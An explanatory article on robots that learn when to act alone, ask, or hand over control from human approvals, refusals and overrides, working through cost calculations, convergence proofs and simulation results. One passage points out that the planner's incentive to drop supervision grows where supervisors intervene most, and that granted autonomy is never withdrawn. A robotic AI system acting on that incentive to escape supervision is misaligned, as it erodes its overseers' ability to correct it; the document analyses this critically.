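# How deployed robots learn their own competence from human feedback, and the risks of updating them in use

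## What does it mean for a robot to know its own competence?

Robots that work among people, such as delivery carts and self-driving cars, do some things reliably on their own and others only with help. Some of them keep an explicit estimate of what they can do reliably without help, called a competence model, and revise it when a person approves a planned action, refuses it, or takes the controls. Here, a robot "knows" its competence if it stores this estimate as numbers and uses them to choose what to do next. The subject draws on robotics, the mathematics of planning under uncertainty, and the study of how people supervise machines.

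*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) simulates a robot that carries packages across a university campus. On its way it meets crossings with no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic, and doors in blue, green or red. The robot can see the colours but has not been told what they mean, and their meaning changes from building to building. Its model of the campus also leaves out differences in visibility between crossings. At each door or crossing, it can go ahead alone, go ahead while a person watches, ask first, or hand the controls to a person. At first, the researchers allowed the robot only to ask or hand over control at doors and crossings, but let it drive by itself elsewhere.

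Competence here means how independently a robot can act properly in a given situation, so it depends on both the robot and the situation. The same robot may be competent to open a blue door on its own in the library but need help with a blue door in the chemistry building.

The idea goes back to space engineering. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) used "adjustable autonomy" to mean a system's ability to move between many levels of autonomy while it operates, whether a user, another system or the machine itself makes the change. A radio signal can take 40 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back, and they thought it simpler to build a controller that can call for help than one that can handle everything. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied how to hand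 over control, using software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group for over six months. Because a user might never answer, the assistants planned whole sequences of handovers and could delay a meeting to gain time. At Carnegie Mellon University, a robot called CoBot had no arms and had to ask the people around it for help. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) gave each of its actions a probability of success and had it ask whenever that probability fell below a threshold. The probability was zero for opening a door, while for driving down a corridor it depended on how precisely the robot could locate itself. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) described CoBot-2 in daily use in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*.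 It asked people who were already taking the lift to press the buttons and hold the door. In *CoBots*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2015) reported that four such robots had covered more than 1,000 km. Basich and colleagues present their own work as the next step, in which the robot learns its limits from people's responses.

### The policy, the competence model and the supervisor's opinion

The policy is the rule or trained network that chooses the robot's actions. The competence model is the robot's estimate of how independently it can carry out those actions. The supervisor also has an opinion of the robot, which is visible only in what he or she approves or stops. Each of these three can change without the others, though people often conflate them, as in "the robot has got better at doors."

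A robot's policy, its estimate of its own competence, and its supervisor's opinion of it can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose engineers install a new steering network overnight. The policy changes, but the competence model still describes the old network, and the supervisor hasn't noticed any difference. Or suppose the supervisor approves twenty attempts in a row at the same blue door. The competence estimate changes, but the robot pushes the door exactly as it did before, and the supervisor, who always thought it could manage, still does. The supervisor's opinion could also change first. After hearing that a similar robot clipped a cyclist in another city, the supervisor might reach for the controls at every crossing the next day, but nothing inside the robot changes until those interventions reach its records.

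*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal account of the method, uses human responses to update the robot's competence model but not its model of the physical world. The responses can still affect the robot's route, because its policy chooses an action and a level of autonomy as a pair. A lower competence estimate for one crossing can therefore send the robot round by the car park, but it does not change how the robot drives over the crossing if it does cross there.

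In a competence-aware system, a type of planning model, a robot's competence is the level of autonomy with the least expected cost given how the human actually responds. Competence therefore depends partly on the supervisor's opinion, and two identical robots with different supervisors can have different competence. The researchers who developed the model openly accept that the system is only as competent as its human authority believes it to be. They prefer this definition to picking an arbitrary success rate above which a robot counts as competent. It also lets the robot account for dangers that its sensors miss, such as black ice on a pavement. However, because the measure depends on both the robot and the supervisor, a supervisor who trusts the robot too much can raise its measured competence without any gain in skill.

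A preliminary analysis in the 2022 article provides some evidence that supervisors differ. It covers two safety drivers on a prototype self-driving car. One feature of the driving scene went with slightly fewer overrides of a given type for one driver (a correlation of −0.146) and more of them for the other (0.255). These are weak correlations from two people, so they show that drivers can differ but little about how large the differences usually are.

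### Four levels and four signals

Both versions of the model use the same four levels of autonomy. Under manual control ("no autonomy"), a person performs the action. Under prior approval ("verified autonomy"), the robot states what it intends to do and waits for approval. Under supervision, it acts immediately while a person stands ready to take over. When unsupervised, it acts without needing a person.

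The human can approve, disapprove, override the robot or give no signal. An override is an intervention in which the supervisor takes control while the robot is acting. Which signals can occur depends on the level, and the two versions differ slightly.

| Level of autonomy | What the person does | Signals in the 2020 model | Signals in the 2022 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Performs the action | None defined | No signal |
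| Prior approval | Answers a request before the action | Approval, disapproval | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervision | Watches, ready to take over | Override, no signal | Override, no signal |
| Unsupervised | Need not be present | None defined | Override, no signal |

Because of the difference in the bottom row, a robot in the 2020 model gets no further human evidence about a door once it has earned permission to open that door unsupervised. In the 2022 model, someone who happens to be there can still grab the controls. If nobody intervenes, that is mild evidence that the action was fine when a supervisor was watching closely, but no evidence when the corridor was empty.

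The autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use in each situation, and it can include provisional limits as well as legal or technical ones. The feedback profile holds the robot's estimate of how likely each feedback signal is in each situation at each level.

### States, actions and expected cost

To turn these records into a decision, the robot needs a planning model, which divides the world into states. A state describes the details relevant to the choice at one moment, for example "at the east door of the library; door blue; door closed". An action is something the robot can do in that state. Doors stick and people step out, so an action can lead to different next states. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Each action also has a cost, C(s, a), which might be measured in seconds or arbitrary units.

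A policy, written π, names an action for every state. Its expected cost V(s) is the average total the robot would pay from state *s* to its destination if it could make the same trip very many times:

V(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In plain words, pay for the next action, then add the expected cost from wherever it leads, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Say a push at the door costs 1 and works 80% of the time, and a failed push leaves the robot where it was. Counting only the cost of getting through, V = 1 + 0.2V, which gives 1.25. If a detour to an open entrance costs 3, the robot should push, and it should go on preferring to push until the chance of success drops below one in three.

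Competence-aware planning adds people to this calculation. The state also records the level of autonomy at which the robot last acted, because a person who is already watching may respond differently from one who is not. Each action pairs what the robot does with a level of autonomy, such as "cross, under supervision". The planner adds two terms to the ordinary cost, one for using the level (waiting for a remote operator, for instance) and one for the person's effort. The feedback profile affects the transition probabilities, because the robot stays where it is after a disapproval and ends up wherever the person takes it after an override.

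The 2022 article gives costs for a simulated car that can also be applied to the campus crossing. Manual control costs the human 10, answering a request costs 2, supervising costs 1 and unsupervised operation costs nothing. A disapproval adds 3 and an override adds 10. If the chance of an override is 10%, crossing under supervision has an expected human-related cost of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. If the human is equally likely to disapprove a request, and takes manual control after each disapproval, asking first has an expected cost of 2 + 0.1 × (3 + 10) = 3.3. Handing over at once costs 10, which is better than crossing under supervision only if the chance of an override is above 90%.

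On these figures, asking first is never better than supervision, as long as refusals are as likely as overrides. Designers should be cautious about this result because the calculation assumes that an override always comes in time, and the reason for asking before a robot rolls into traffic is that it might not. Unsupervised crossing looks better still, since it requires nothing from the human and the model includes no overrides at that level. The simulated car's autonomy profile prevents this at first by ruling out unsupervised operation at intersections and beside obstructions. The calculation finds the lowest-cost level that the profile permits, but it doesn't assess whether those permissions are wise unless the model includes the cost of accidents.

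### Calibration

All of this depends on the probabilities being about right. Estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. Suppose the campus robot puts the chance of an override at 10% for each of 100 supervised crossings. If the supervisor takes over about ten times, the estimate is well calibrated. If the supervisor takes over thirty times, the robot is overconfident and may choose the wrong route. With the costs above, it calculates a cost of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 for the crossing, but the true expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the route by the car park has a total cost of 3, the robot will choose the crossing every time, even though the car park route is better.

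Small samples make this hard to detect. If the true override rate is 10%, three or more overrides in ten crossings would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, while thirty or more in a hundred would almost never occur by chance.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a robot can distinguish easy situations from hard ones. Suppose half the crossings on campus never lead to an override and the other half do so 40% of the time. A robot that predicts 20% everywhere is perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell which crossings are bad. And because the robot is predicting the supervisor's response, it can be accurate in predicting no override just because the supervisor has stopped watching.

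### Why testing before deployment cannot settle it

Basich and colleagues argue, in both versions of their work, that developers can't simply measure a robot's competence in advance and load the results into it. Nobody can list every situation an open environment will produce, and testing can lead even cautious developers to think a system is more competent than it is. In the campus door example, a robot tested in one building has learned a colour code that may be wrong in the next.

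The definition itself supplies a further reason, and it seems to me the stronger one.

The definition gives another, probably stronger, reason. If competence depends on how a particular person responds, no test can establish it before that person has met the robot. People's responses also change with experience. Developers cannot fully foresee how people's confidence in a robot will change after it makes errors, according to *Introspective Autonomy*, a project description from AMRL, a laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. Basich (2020), in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, expects a robot's initial policy to rely on people too much in some circumstances and too little in others, and expects the resulting waste and risk of failure to grow as long as nobody can safely adjust the policy.

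There are two ways to adjust a robot's estimates of its own competence. With continuous updating, the robot changes its own model while in service, which is called an online update. If the supervisor overrides it at a crossing at nine o'clock, its estimate for that crossing is lower a minute later. With periodic retraining, the robot only keeps logs. The developer collects them, retrains the models, tests the result and sends out a new software version, perhaps weeks later. Continuous updating can catch up with a door whose lock changed this morning, but a careless override takes effect just as quickly, and nobody has checked it. Periodic retraining gives the developer a fixed version to test, but every robot is out of date until the new version arrives.

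The competence-aware design combines the two. In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues have the robot revise its feedback profile after each action. It revises its autonomy profile less often and needs a person's permission to add a level. They suggest software updates for correcting the robot's model of the physical world. They tested the design in simulation and, in preliminary form, on a vehicle prototype, so the tests don't show which arrangement commercial fleets use.

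The two kinds of change also interfere with each other. Basich notes that once engineers modify the system, the robot can no longer strictly rely on what it learned before, but discarding all of that feedback would be wasteful because it takes a lot of human effort to collect. He suggests moving the robot to a more cautious level of autonomy in every situation the modification affects, then letting it earn back the higher levels. He also points out that engineers cannot easily tell in advance which situations those are.

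## How does a robot learn its competence from approvals and overrides?

A robot needs a way to turn approvals, refusals and overrides into a decision about what to do next, whether it is earning a level of autonomy for the first time or regaining it after a software change. In the 2022 article by Basich and colleagues, the robot predicts people's responses and compares the cost of each level. If a level outside its permissions appears to have the lowest cost, the robot can ask for it.

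### The three models

The robot plans with three models. Engineers write the domain model, which describes the campus and the robot's movements, before deployment. The autonomy model describes the levels and permissions, and the feedback model describes the person.

| Model | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | S, A | States and actions |
| Domain | T, C | Transition probabilities and action costs |
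| Domain | s₀, G | Starting state and goal states |
| Autonomy | L | Levels: l₀ manual control, l₁ prior approval, l₂ supervision, l₃ unsupervised |
| Autonomy | κ | Autonomy profile: the permitted levels for each action in each situation |
| Autonomy | μ | Cost of using a level |
| Feedback | Σ | Signals: ⊕ approval, ⊖ disapproval, ⊘ override, ∅ no signal |
| Feedback | λ | Feedback profile: how likely each signal is |
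| Feedback | ρ | Cost to the person |
| Feedback | τ_H | Where the robot ends up when the person takes control |

The robot learns λ and τ_H while in use, and λ̂ is its current estimate of the feedback profile λ. If it knew both λ and τ_H exactly, it could compute its competence immediately.

A designer can use the cost μ to penalise the extra energy that sharper sensing uses, or to add a small penalty for every change of level so that the robot doesn't keep switching a person between watching and driving. The cost ρ covers the person's time and effort. Basich and colleagues accept that this is crude, because the model looks back only one step, and someone who has taken over six times in an hour is more tired than someone who has taken over once. The planner minimises a weighted sum of C, μ and ρ. The designer picks the weights, and a heavier weight on ρ gives a robot that takes longer routes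 to avoid bothering people.

Adding levels makes the planning problem much bigger. A state becomes a pair (s, l), where l is the level the robot last used, and an action becomes a pair (a, l′), where l′ is the level it chooses now. A campus with 200 states and five actions has 1,000 state-action combinations. With four levels, it has 800 states and 20 actions, or 16,000 combinations, and no supervisor will give feedback on all of them. In their experiments, Basich and colleagues therefore estimated λ with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Overrides at one crossing can then raise the expected override rate at another crossing with the same traffic and visibility.

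### What each level does to the next state

Under manual control, the person decides what happens. At the other levels, the outcome depends partly on the robot and partly on how the person responds. The probability of reaching state s′ is:

- under manual control (l₀): τ_H(s, a, s′)
- under prior approval (l₁): λ(⊕) T₂(s, a, s′) + λ(⊖) [s = s′]
- under supervision (l₂) or unsupervised (l₃): λ(∅) T(s, a, s′) + λ(⊘) τ_H(s, a, s′)

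The square bracket equals 1 if the robot is still where it was and 0 otherwise. T₂ stands for the outcome under supervision, because the person still watches an approved action as it runs and can override it.

If a door opens for 80% of the robot's pushes, and a person watching takes over on a quarter of attempts and always gets it open, the robot gets through on a given attempt with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85. The extra five percentage points come from the person, since the robot pushes no better than before. Basich and colleagues leave out the handover, although they note that in practice it can take an indefinite time, which hardly matters at a door but might at a crossing.

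A refusal leaves the robot in the same place, so it can get stuck. Basich and colleagues prove that if a robot's only level of autonomy is acting with prior approval, and the person always refuses, no plan gets it to its destination. Manual control prevents this because the person can always finish the job, though this takes the person's effort.

The other problem is that the robot may keep repeating a refused request. The state records the last level but not the last answer, so nothing in the equations makes a second request less likely to succeed than the first. Suppose that a request costs 2, a refusal costs another 3 and has a 25% chance, the action costs 1, and manual control costs 10. If we leave out the cost of supervision after approval, repeating the request until somebody says yes has an expected cost of about 4.7, while accepting the refusal and handing over has an expected cost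 of 6.25. The planner would therefore choose to keep asking. In their driving simulation, Basich and colleagues prevent this by making the vehicle choose a different action after a refusal.

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) objects to combining a person's judgement with the physics of an action in one transition function. The objection is to how the model is organised, since the paper grants that a rich enough transition function can represent both. Instead, the designer first specifies how a proposal is resolved, given the level of autonomy and the person's attention, and then separately specifies what happens when the resulting action runs. If inattention should always trigger a fallback, the designer can write that rule once instead of building it into every door and crossing. The paper offers a formal framework and an illustration in navigation, but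 doesn't show that robots learn better this way. Still, including attention in the state allows a distinction that the competence-aware model misses, because that model uses the same symbol, ∅, for a supervisor who watched closely and let the robot go on and for one who was looking at a phone.

### Competence as a least cost

The robot's competence for action a in state s is written χ(s, a):

χ(s, a) = the level l with the smallest q*(s, (a, l); λ_H)

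Here λ_H is the person's true pattern of responses, and q* is the expected total cost of taking the action at level l and then following the best plan to the destination. The robot has only the estimate λ̂, so it can only estimate its competence.

The answer will usually be the highest level that the person allows. But Basich and colleagues point out that a higher level can bring so many interventions that it is worse overall. For example, somebody uneasy about the robot might agree to supervised crossings and then grab the controls nearly every time. The robot would do better to hand over control at the kerb.

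### One cycle at a crossing

Suppose the campus robot has tried one busy crossing ten times under supervision, and the supervisor has taken over twice. The robot now arrives for an eleventh attempt.

The robot first needs to estimate the probability of an override. Two overrides in ten attempts is a rate of 20%, but ten attempts are few, and a robot using raw frequencies would put the chance at zero if it had never been overridden. A common remedy is a uniform prior, which treats every override rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first attempt. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary override and one imaginary clean attempt to the record, so the estimate becomes (2 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 3/12, or 25%.

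In this example, the costs for the person are the same as before (supervision 1, an override 10, manual control 10), and the crossing itself costs 1 at any level. For simplicity, every crossing succeeds, and the example omits prior approval.

| Level | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 1 + 10 | 11 |
| Supervision | 1 + 1 + 0.25 × 10 | 4.5 |
| Unsupervised | 1 | 1 |

The robot's autonomy profile doesn't include unsupervised crossing, so the robot crosses under supervision. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot stores one labelled example: the situation, the autonomy level it last used, the action, the level it has just used, and the label "no signal". The estimated chance of a takeover drops to 3/13, about 23%, and the expected cost of the next supervised crossing drops to about 4.3. If the supervisor takes over instead, the estimate rises to 4/13 and the expected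 cost to about 5.1.

Then the robot replans. If the route by the car park has a total cost of 5, one override is enough to change the route, since 5.1 is more than 5. The robot then stops using that crossing and gets no more feedback there, so it can't find out whether the two overrides in ten were just bad luck.

After replanning, the robot may ask for a new level because unsupervised crossing has a cost of only 1, as the last row of the table shows. That cost is low because the example assigns no cost to accidents. If a collision had a cost of 1,000, a 1% chance of one would raise the cost of crossing alone to 11, the same as manual control. Assuming a supervisor would always prevent the collision, crossing alone would have a lower cost than supervised crossing only if the chance of a collision were below 0.35%. But the robot can't learn that chance from the supervisor, because overrides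 change only the feedback model and collision probabilities are part of the domain model.

Each override raises the robot's estimate of the penalty for crossing with supervision, while the penalty for crossing alone stays at 1. Perversely, the robot therefore has more to gain from losing its supervisor at the crossings where supervisors intervene most. Crossing alone would reduce the penalty by 3.5 per crossing after two overrides in ten attempts, compared with about 1.8 after none. The example, like the simulated car's model, assumes no overrides at the unsupervised level, so only the need for permission keeps the robot from crossing alone.

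### Asking for a higher level

Basich and colleagues extend the autonomy profile through what they call gated exploration. For a given situation and action, the robot randomly draws a level from those it is already allowed to use and those directly next to them in the ordering. If the level is already allowed, nothing changes. If it is new, the robot asks the person and adds the level to κ(s, a) only if the person approves.

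The draw favours levels with a low expected cost, q, because the basic formula weights each candidate by exp(−q). For the table above, it gives the unsupervised level about 97% of the probability. With ten clean attempts and no overrides, that level would get about 86%. So a robot using this formula is somewhat more likely to ask to cross alone after a worse record. In the experiments, Basich and colleagues add a running score for each level, which makes the draw much more even, but the robot still has to rely mostly on the person's answer.

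They also define the property that this answer protects, called level-safety. Let κ_H(s, a) be the set of levels that the person would ever allow for action a in situation s. The system is level-safe if κ(s, a) lies inside κ_H(s, a) for every s and a, which means the robot holds no permission that the person would never give.

If a system starts out level-safe, gated exploration keeps it level-safe. The profile grows only when the person approves a new level, and by definition the person approves only levels in κ_H. Every added level is therefore in κ_H, so the whole profile stays inside κ_H.

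The argument is sound, but it almost restates the definitions. "Safe" here means only "permitted by the human", and the human may be wrong about the robot. The definition is even looser than that, because κ_H contains every level that the person allows with any probability above zero. A supervisor might refuse unsupervised crossing 99 times and then allow it once, at the end of a long shift. That level was in κ_H all along, so the system stays level-safe, and the robot may cross alone the next morning because gated exploration has no step that removes a level.

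The result also depends on the starting profile. If the engineers begin with a permission that the person would never have given, asking about later ones doesn't correct it. Basich and colleagues advise tight limits where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser limits where the consequences would be minor. They warn against both extremes. Allowing only one level for each action makes planning quick but can permanently rule out the best plan. With no limits, the best plan is available, but the search takes longer and the robot can act at levels nobody wants.

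Some limits on a robot's autonomy should be fixed, while others can change as it learns. In the paper's examples, the law may forbid a car to drive itself in a school zone, while a rule that it must ask before edging forward with no visibility may be provisional. Gated exploration does not distinguish between these two kinds of limit, so a designer has to stop the robot from requesting autonomy levels that the law forbids.

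Instead of relying on the profile, the robot could start with every level permitted if a supervisor always stepped in before it broke a hard limit. Basich and colleagues note that this shifts the burden of safety from the designer to the operator. That burden would be heavy for an operator at a busy crossing.

### The convergence theorem

Basich and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the robot converges to the right level as it receives more feedback. They call the system level-optimal when the robot acts at its competence in every state, as determined by the true χ(s, a) and not the robot's estimate of it. Their theorem covers a robot that follows gated exploration and stops exploring once another signal would have almost no value. The system converges to level-optimality as the number of signals goes to infinity, provided that the robot keeps receiving feedback on every combination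 of state and action and that a chain of levels the person would permit leads from the starting profile to the right level.

The main step uses the law of large numbers. If each signal is an independent draw from the same distribution λ_H, the observed frequencies approach the true ones. Eventually, one more override or approval is unlikely to change which level has the lowest cost. The robot then picks the permitted level with the lowest estimated cost. Because its estimates are now close to the truth, this level is its competence, provided that the person has already permitted the level that matches its competence. This condition matters because the robot no longer explores.

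Such convergence can be slow. If the true override rate is 25%, the observed frequency is typically off by about 14 percentage points after ten attempts and about 4 after a hundred. The theorem doesn't limit how long the robot takes to converge or how many accidents happen before then.

It also doesn't require the person to be right. Basich and colleagues call a person ε-consistent if they give the "ground truth" signal at least a fraction ε of the time, so a higher ε means a steadier person. The ground truth here is a fixed rule that links what the person notices to a response. A supervisor who overrides at every blue door because of a mistaken belief about them is perfectly consistent, and the robot will converge on that belief.

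In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) criticize their own group's earlier model. Following a critique by other researchers, they write that it assumes a single operator who is perfectly consistent and perfectly safe, and that it treats the human as a "stationary black box oracle". The 2022 article allows for errors, so it does not assume perfect consistency, but the other criticisms seem fair. Their paper extends the model to several operators whose condition can vary. The 2023 dissertation *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* relaxes other assumptions, including that a person reacts only to what the robot is doing now and never to what it seems about to do.

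Stationarity is the assumption most likely to fail in ordinary use. The theorem requires λ_H to stay the same, but a supervisor who has watched a robot cross safely fifty times will probably respond differently on the fifty-first. Basich and colleagues concede this, but argue that responses should eventually settle down as long as the robot's underlying abilities stay fixed, and that early mistakes then stop affecting the result. They suggest speeding this up with a training period for the supervisor and written criteria for when to intervene. Their argument is reasonable for a robot whose software never changes, but each update that alters the robot's abilities gives people a reason to revise their opinion of it again.

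The robot must also keep encountering every situation, but a good planner tends to prevent this. In the example above, one override was enough to send the robot round by the car park. Gated exploration makes the robot try new levels, but it doesn't make it try crossings that its planner avoids. A designer could have the robot return occasionally to places where it had trouble, though some of those trips would seem to waste a supervisor's time.

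Finally, a robot may never reach a level of autonomy that people would allow if they refuse a level it must pass through first. At doors, the campus robot starts with only manual control and prior approval, and it must work under supervision before it can open one unsupervised. Suppose the building manager would let it open the library door alone at night but has nobody to supervise it first. She refuses every request for supervision, so the robot never gets to request unsupervised operation.

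### What the simulations found

In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues used only simulations to measure how well the method learns, with software in place of the people. The overrides from two safety drivers on a prototype car show that drivers can differ, but they don't show how well a car learns its competence on real roads.

In one experiment, a simulated car navigates a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts, where intersections can have pedestrians, other vehicles and blocked views, and parked vehicles can obstruct the roads. On a fixed route, both the expected cost and the average cost over 100 simulated trips improved with fewer than 40 feedback signals, and the car did much better than one that always drove under supervision. That baseline is rather easy to beat, because it uses a supervisor even on quiet streets and never hands over control in advance where an override is nearly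 certain. A comparison with a sensible fixed rule, such as handing over at every crowded intersection with a blocked view, would have shown more clearly how much the learning adds.

With random start and end points, the car reached the right level in all reachable states. Without the competence model, the number of signals people had to give grew linearly over the 100 trips. The car also changed its routes, and by the hundredth trip it was avoiding the centre of Amherst and the university, where pedestrians, obstructed views and single-lane roads are common. This saves the supervisor work, and it is also an example of the starvation problem. The experiment's random trips ensured that the car could still visit the whole map, but a delivery robot with a regular round would not have that help.

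Basich and colleagues varied how consistent the simulated supervisor was. A supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 had to give roughly twice as many signals as one at 0.9 or 1.0 before the car reached the right levels. This may be partly because of how they simulated permission. The program automatically granted the unsupervised level whenever the car asked for it and the likelihood of an override was below 15%. A supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 responds at random a fifth of the time, and under supervision half of those random responses are overrides. That supervisor therefore overrides a perfectly safe turn 10% of the time, compared with 5% for a supervisor at 0.9, and it takes more data to distinguish 10% from 15% than 5% from 15%.

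The threshold is also awkward because Basich and colleagues define competence by cost partly to avoid choosing an arbitrary success rate, yet the simulated gate uses such a cut-off. Under the counting rule from the crossing example, five attempts in a row without an override would bring the estimated chance of an override below 15%, but that doesn't settle how many should be enough.

In another test, the simulated supervisor's consistency started at 0.6 and rose with experience, and the car learned about as fast as it did with a steady supervisor at 0.9 or 1.0. Basich and colleagues take this as a sign that the method copes with people who begin with a poor understanding of the system. But consistency rose by 0.1 with every trip, so the supervisor was perfectly consistent from the fifth trip onwards. The test therefore covers only brief confusion at the start, not confusion that lasts for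 months or attention that slowly gets worse.

The other driving experiment involves a decision closer to those in which people get hurt. The car has to pass an obstacle by pulling into the oncoming lane, and it can wait, edge forward to see better, or go. This time the domain model includes accidents and assigns a very high cost to a crash. Basich and colleagues left out prior approval, because asking before every move could be impractical or even dangerous when decisions come seconds apart, and they started the car with only manual control and supervision. They also made the gate stricter, at a 5% likelihood of an override instead of 15%. The car reached the right level in every reachable state after slightly more than 100 signals, and its average cost was close to the best possible before then.

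All of those signals were overrides. Some corrected a car that was too timid, such as one that stopped when the road was clear, and others stopped a car that was pulling out without a clear view. Every takeover works in the simulation, so the only penalty for a hundred of them is lost points. A person in a real car would have to make each takeover correctly and in time while the car was still learning.

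The simulated supervisors also followed simple rules, which made either manual control or unsupervised operation the right level in every situation. A robot that fully knew the person's responses should therefore never settle on asking first or on being watched. The driving experiments show that the car can use supervision as a step towards operating unsupervised, but they don't test whether it can recognise a situation where it should stay supervised permanently, as may be the case at many real crossings.

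There is some evidence from physical robots for a related method. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records from 134 simulated missions to train a robot that explores tunnel-like spaces to decide when to call a remote operator. They then compared the learned policy with simpler rules, both in simulation and in a study where people supervised a real robot. One rule raised an alert whenever the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had found no new ground in 10 seconds. Compared with that rule, the learned policy explored better, made more progress per alert and reduced the operators' workload. It helped novices without making experts perform worse.

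This supports the general idea that a robot can learn when help is worth asking for. It doesn't test learning from approvals and overrides during deployment, because the policy stayed fixed after training. Jiang and colleagues also judged each intervention by how much new area the robot covered afterwards, so a person's help could be useless. The simulated drivers in the 2022 article, by contrast, always complete the manoeuvre they take over.

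## What if the human's feedback looks inconsistent?

Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and its model of the campus records only whether a door is open or closed. Its supervisor approves every request to open a push door and refuses every request to open a pull door. Her answers are correct, but they look random to the robot because it can't tell the two kinds of door apart. In their 2022 article, Basich and colleagues use push and pull doors to show what happens when a person relies on a feature that the robot's model leaves out. The robot still converges on a level of autonomy, but it uses the same level for all closed doors, which may be lower than it could handle at push doors.

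More feedback doesn't fix this. If half the doors are pull doors, the estimated chance of a refusal settles at 50%. Suppose the supervisor's overrides follow the same pattern, and she allows unsupervised operation only where the chance of an override is below 15%, as in the article's navigation simulation. The robot will then never be allowed to open a push door alone.

The robot may already have the information it needs. A camera that can detect a door can often detect whether the door has a handle, but the planner doesn't use everything the robot senses, because each feature multiplies the number of states. Four extra yes-or-no features would turn 200 campus states into 3,200. In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (2021), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues therefore start the robot with a few features active and the rest inactive. The robot uses the feedback it has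 already collected to work out which inactive features it needs.

### Finding the missing feature

Suppose the campus robot has made 16 requests to open closed doors. It trains on 12 of them and holds back the other four to check the result. Colour and opening direction are inactive features.

| Door | Training requests | Answers | Held-out requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, push | 4 | All approved | 1 | Approved |
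| Blue, pull | 2 | All refused | 1 | Refused |
| Green, push | 2 | All approved | 1 | Approved |
| Green, pull | 4 | All refused | 1 | Refused |

The robot first looks for states in which it can't predict the person's response. It flags a state if, for some action, no signal has a predicted probability above a chosen threshold. The threshold, written 1 − δ, has to lie between chance and the person's consistency. With four possible signals and a person who is 95% consistent, it must be between 25% and 95%. If the designer sets it at 80%, the robot flags "closed door", since approval and refusal each have a predicted probability of 50%.

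The 2021 paper reports δ = 0.95, which would set the threshold at 5%. This must be a mistake, because at least one of the four signals always has a probability of 25% or more, so the robot would never flag anything.

The robot also checks that the mixed feedback isn't due to chance. If one answer were correct for all closed doors and the supervisor gave it 95% of the time, an even split in 16 requests would occur in about one in three million cases. After only two requests, an even split would occur almost 10% of the time, so the robot should wait for more data.

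Next, the robot picks one of the flagged states and searches the inactive features for ones that separate the signals. Basich and colleagues use a standard method that favours features that are informative about the signal but not redundant with each other. In the training data, the supervisor approved four of the six requests at blue doors and two of the six at green ones, so colour looks somewhat useful, but opening direction separates the answers completely.

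The robot then trains a new feedback profile for each promising feature, or set of features, and tests it on the held-out requests. A profile based on colour predicts approval at blue doors and refusal at green ones, and gets two of the four right. One based on opening direction gets all four right.

Basich and colleagues score the profiles with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. Plain accuracy can mislead when one signal is much more common than the others. In the user study for Korkmaz and Biyik's *MILE* (2025), which models when and how people correct a robot, people intervened about 30–40% of the time. A model that always predicted "no intervention" would have been right 60–70% of the time without learning anything. In the door example, the colour profile scores 0 and the opening-direction profile scores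 1. The 2021 paper accepts a feature if its profile scores above 0.5 and beats the current profile by at least 0.05.

Finally, the robot makes opening direction an active feature, splits "closed door" into "closed push door" and "closed pull door", and recalculates its feedback profile from the stored records, so the supervisor doesn't have to answer any more questions. Using the earlier values (2 for a request, 3 for a refusal and 10 for manual control), and ignoring supervision after approval, the total used to be 2 at a push door and 15 at a pull door, or 8.5 on average. The robot can now hand over at pull doors without asking, which lowers the average to 6. It can also start earning more autonomy at push doors.

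Four held-out requests are too few in practice. If the robot tested 20 useless yes-or-no features on them, there is about a 72% chance that at least one would match all four answers by luck. The designer must also decide which permissions each new state inherits. If the supervisor once allowed the robot to open "closed doors" under supervision, she may not have been thinking of pull doors, so asking her again would be safer.

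Basich and colleagues prove that the process eventually leaves no flagged states if the robot can sense every feature the person uses and keeps getting feedback on every state and action. The first condition is hard to meet, because a person may be reacting to something the robot can't sense, such as black ice.

They also claim that adding a feature never makes a predictable state unpredictable, but this is true only in a technical sense. Suppose a supervisor approves 90 of 100 requests in one state, and a new feature splits them into a group of 80, all approved, and a group of 20, with only 10 approved. The smaller group is now unpredictable, and the claim holds only because the original state no longer exists. The split is still useful because it shows which requests are hard to predict, but it also gives the robot more to learn.

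### Tests on a campus and on the road

In the 2021 campus simulation, the robot initially considered only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open or closed. The simulated supervisor also considered visibility, pedestrian traffic, door size and how the door opened. Basich and colleagues added decoys, such as door colour, which matched door size perfectly in one building. Over 200 deliveries, the robot ignored the decoys and found all four missing features, though it used the time of day in place of pedestrian traffic, which it couldn't sense. This substitute works as long as the campus keeps its usual timetable, but it might fail on an open day or in the holidays.

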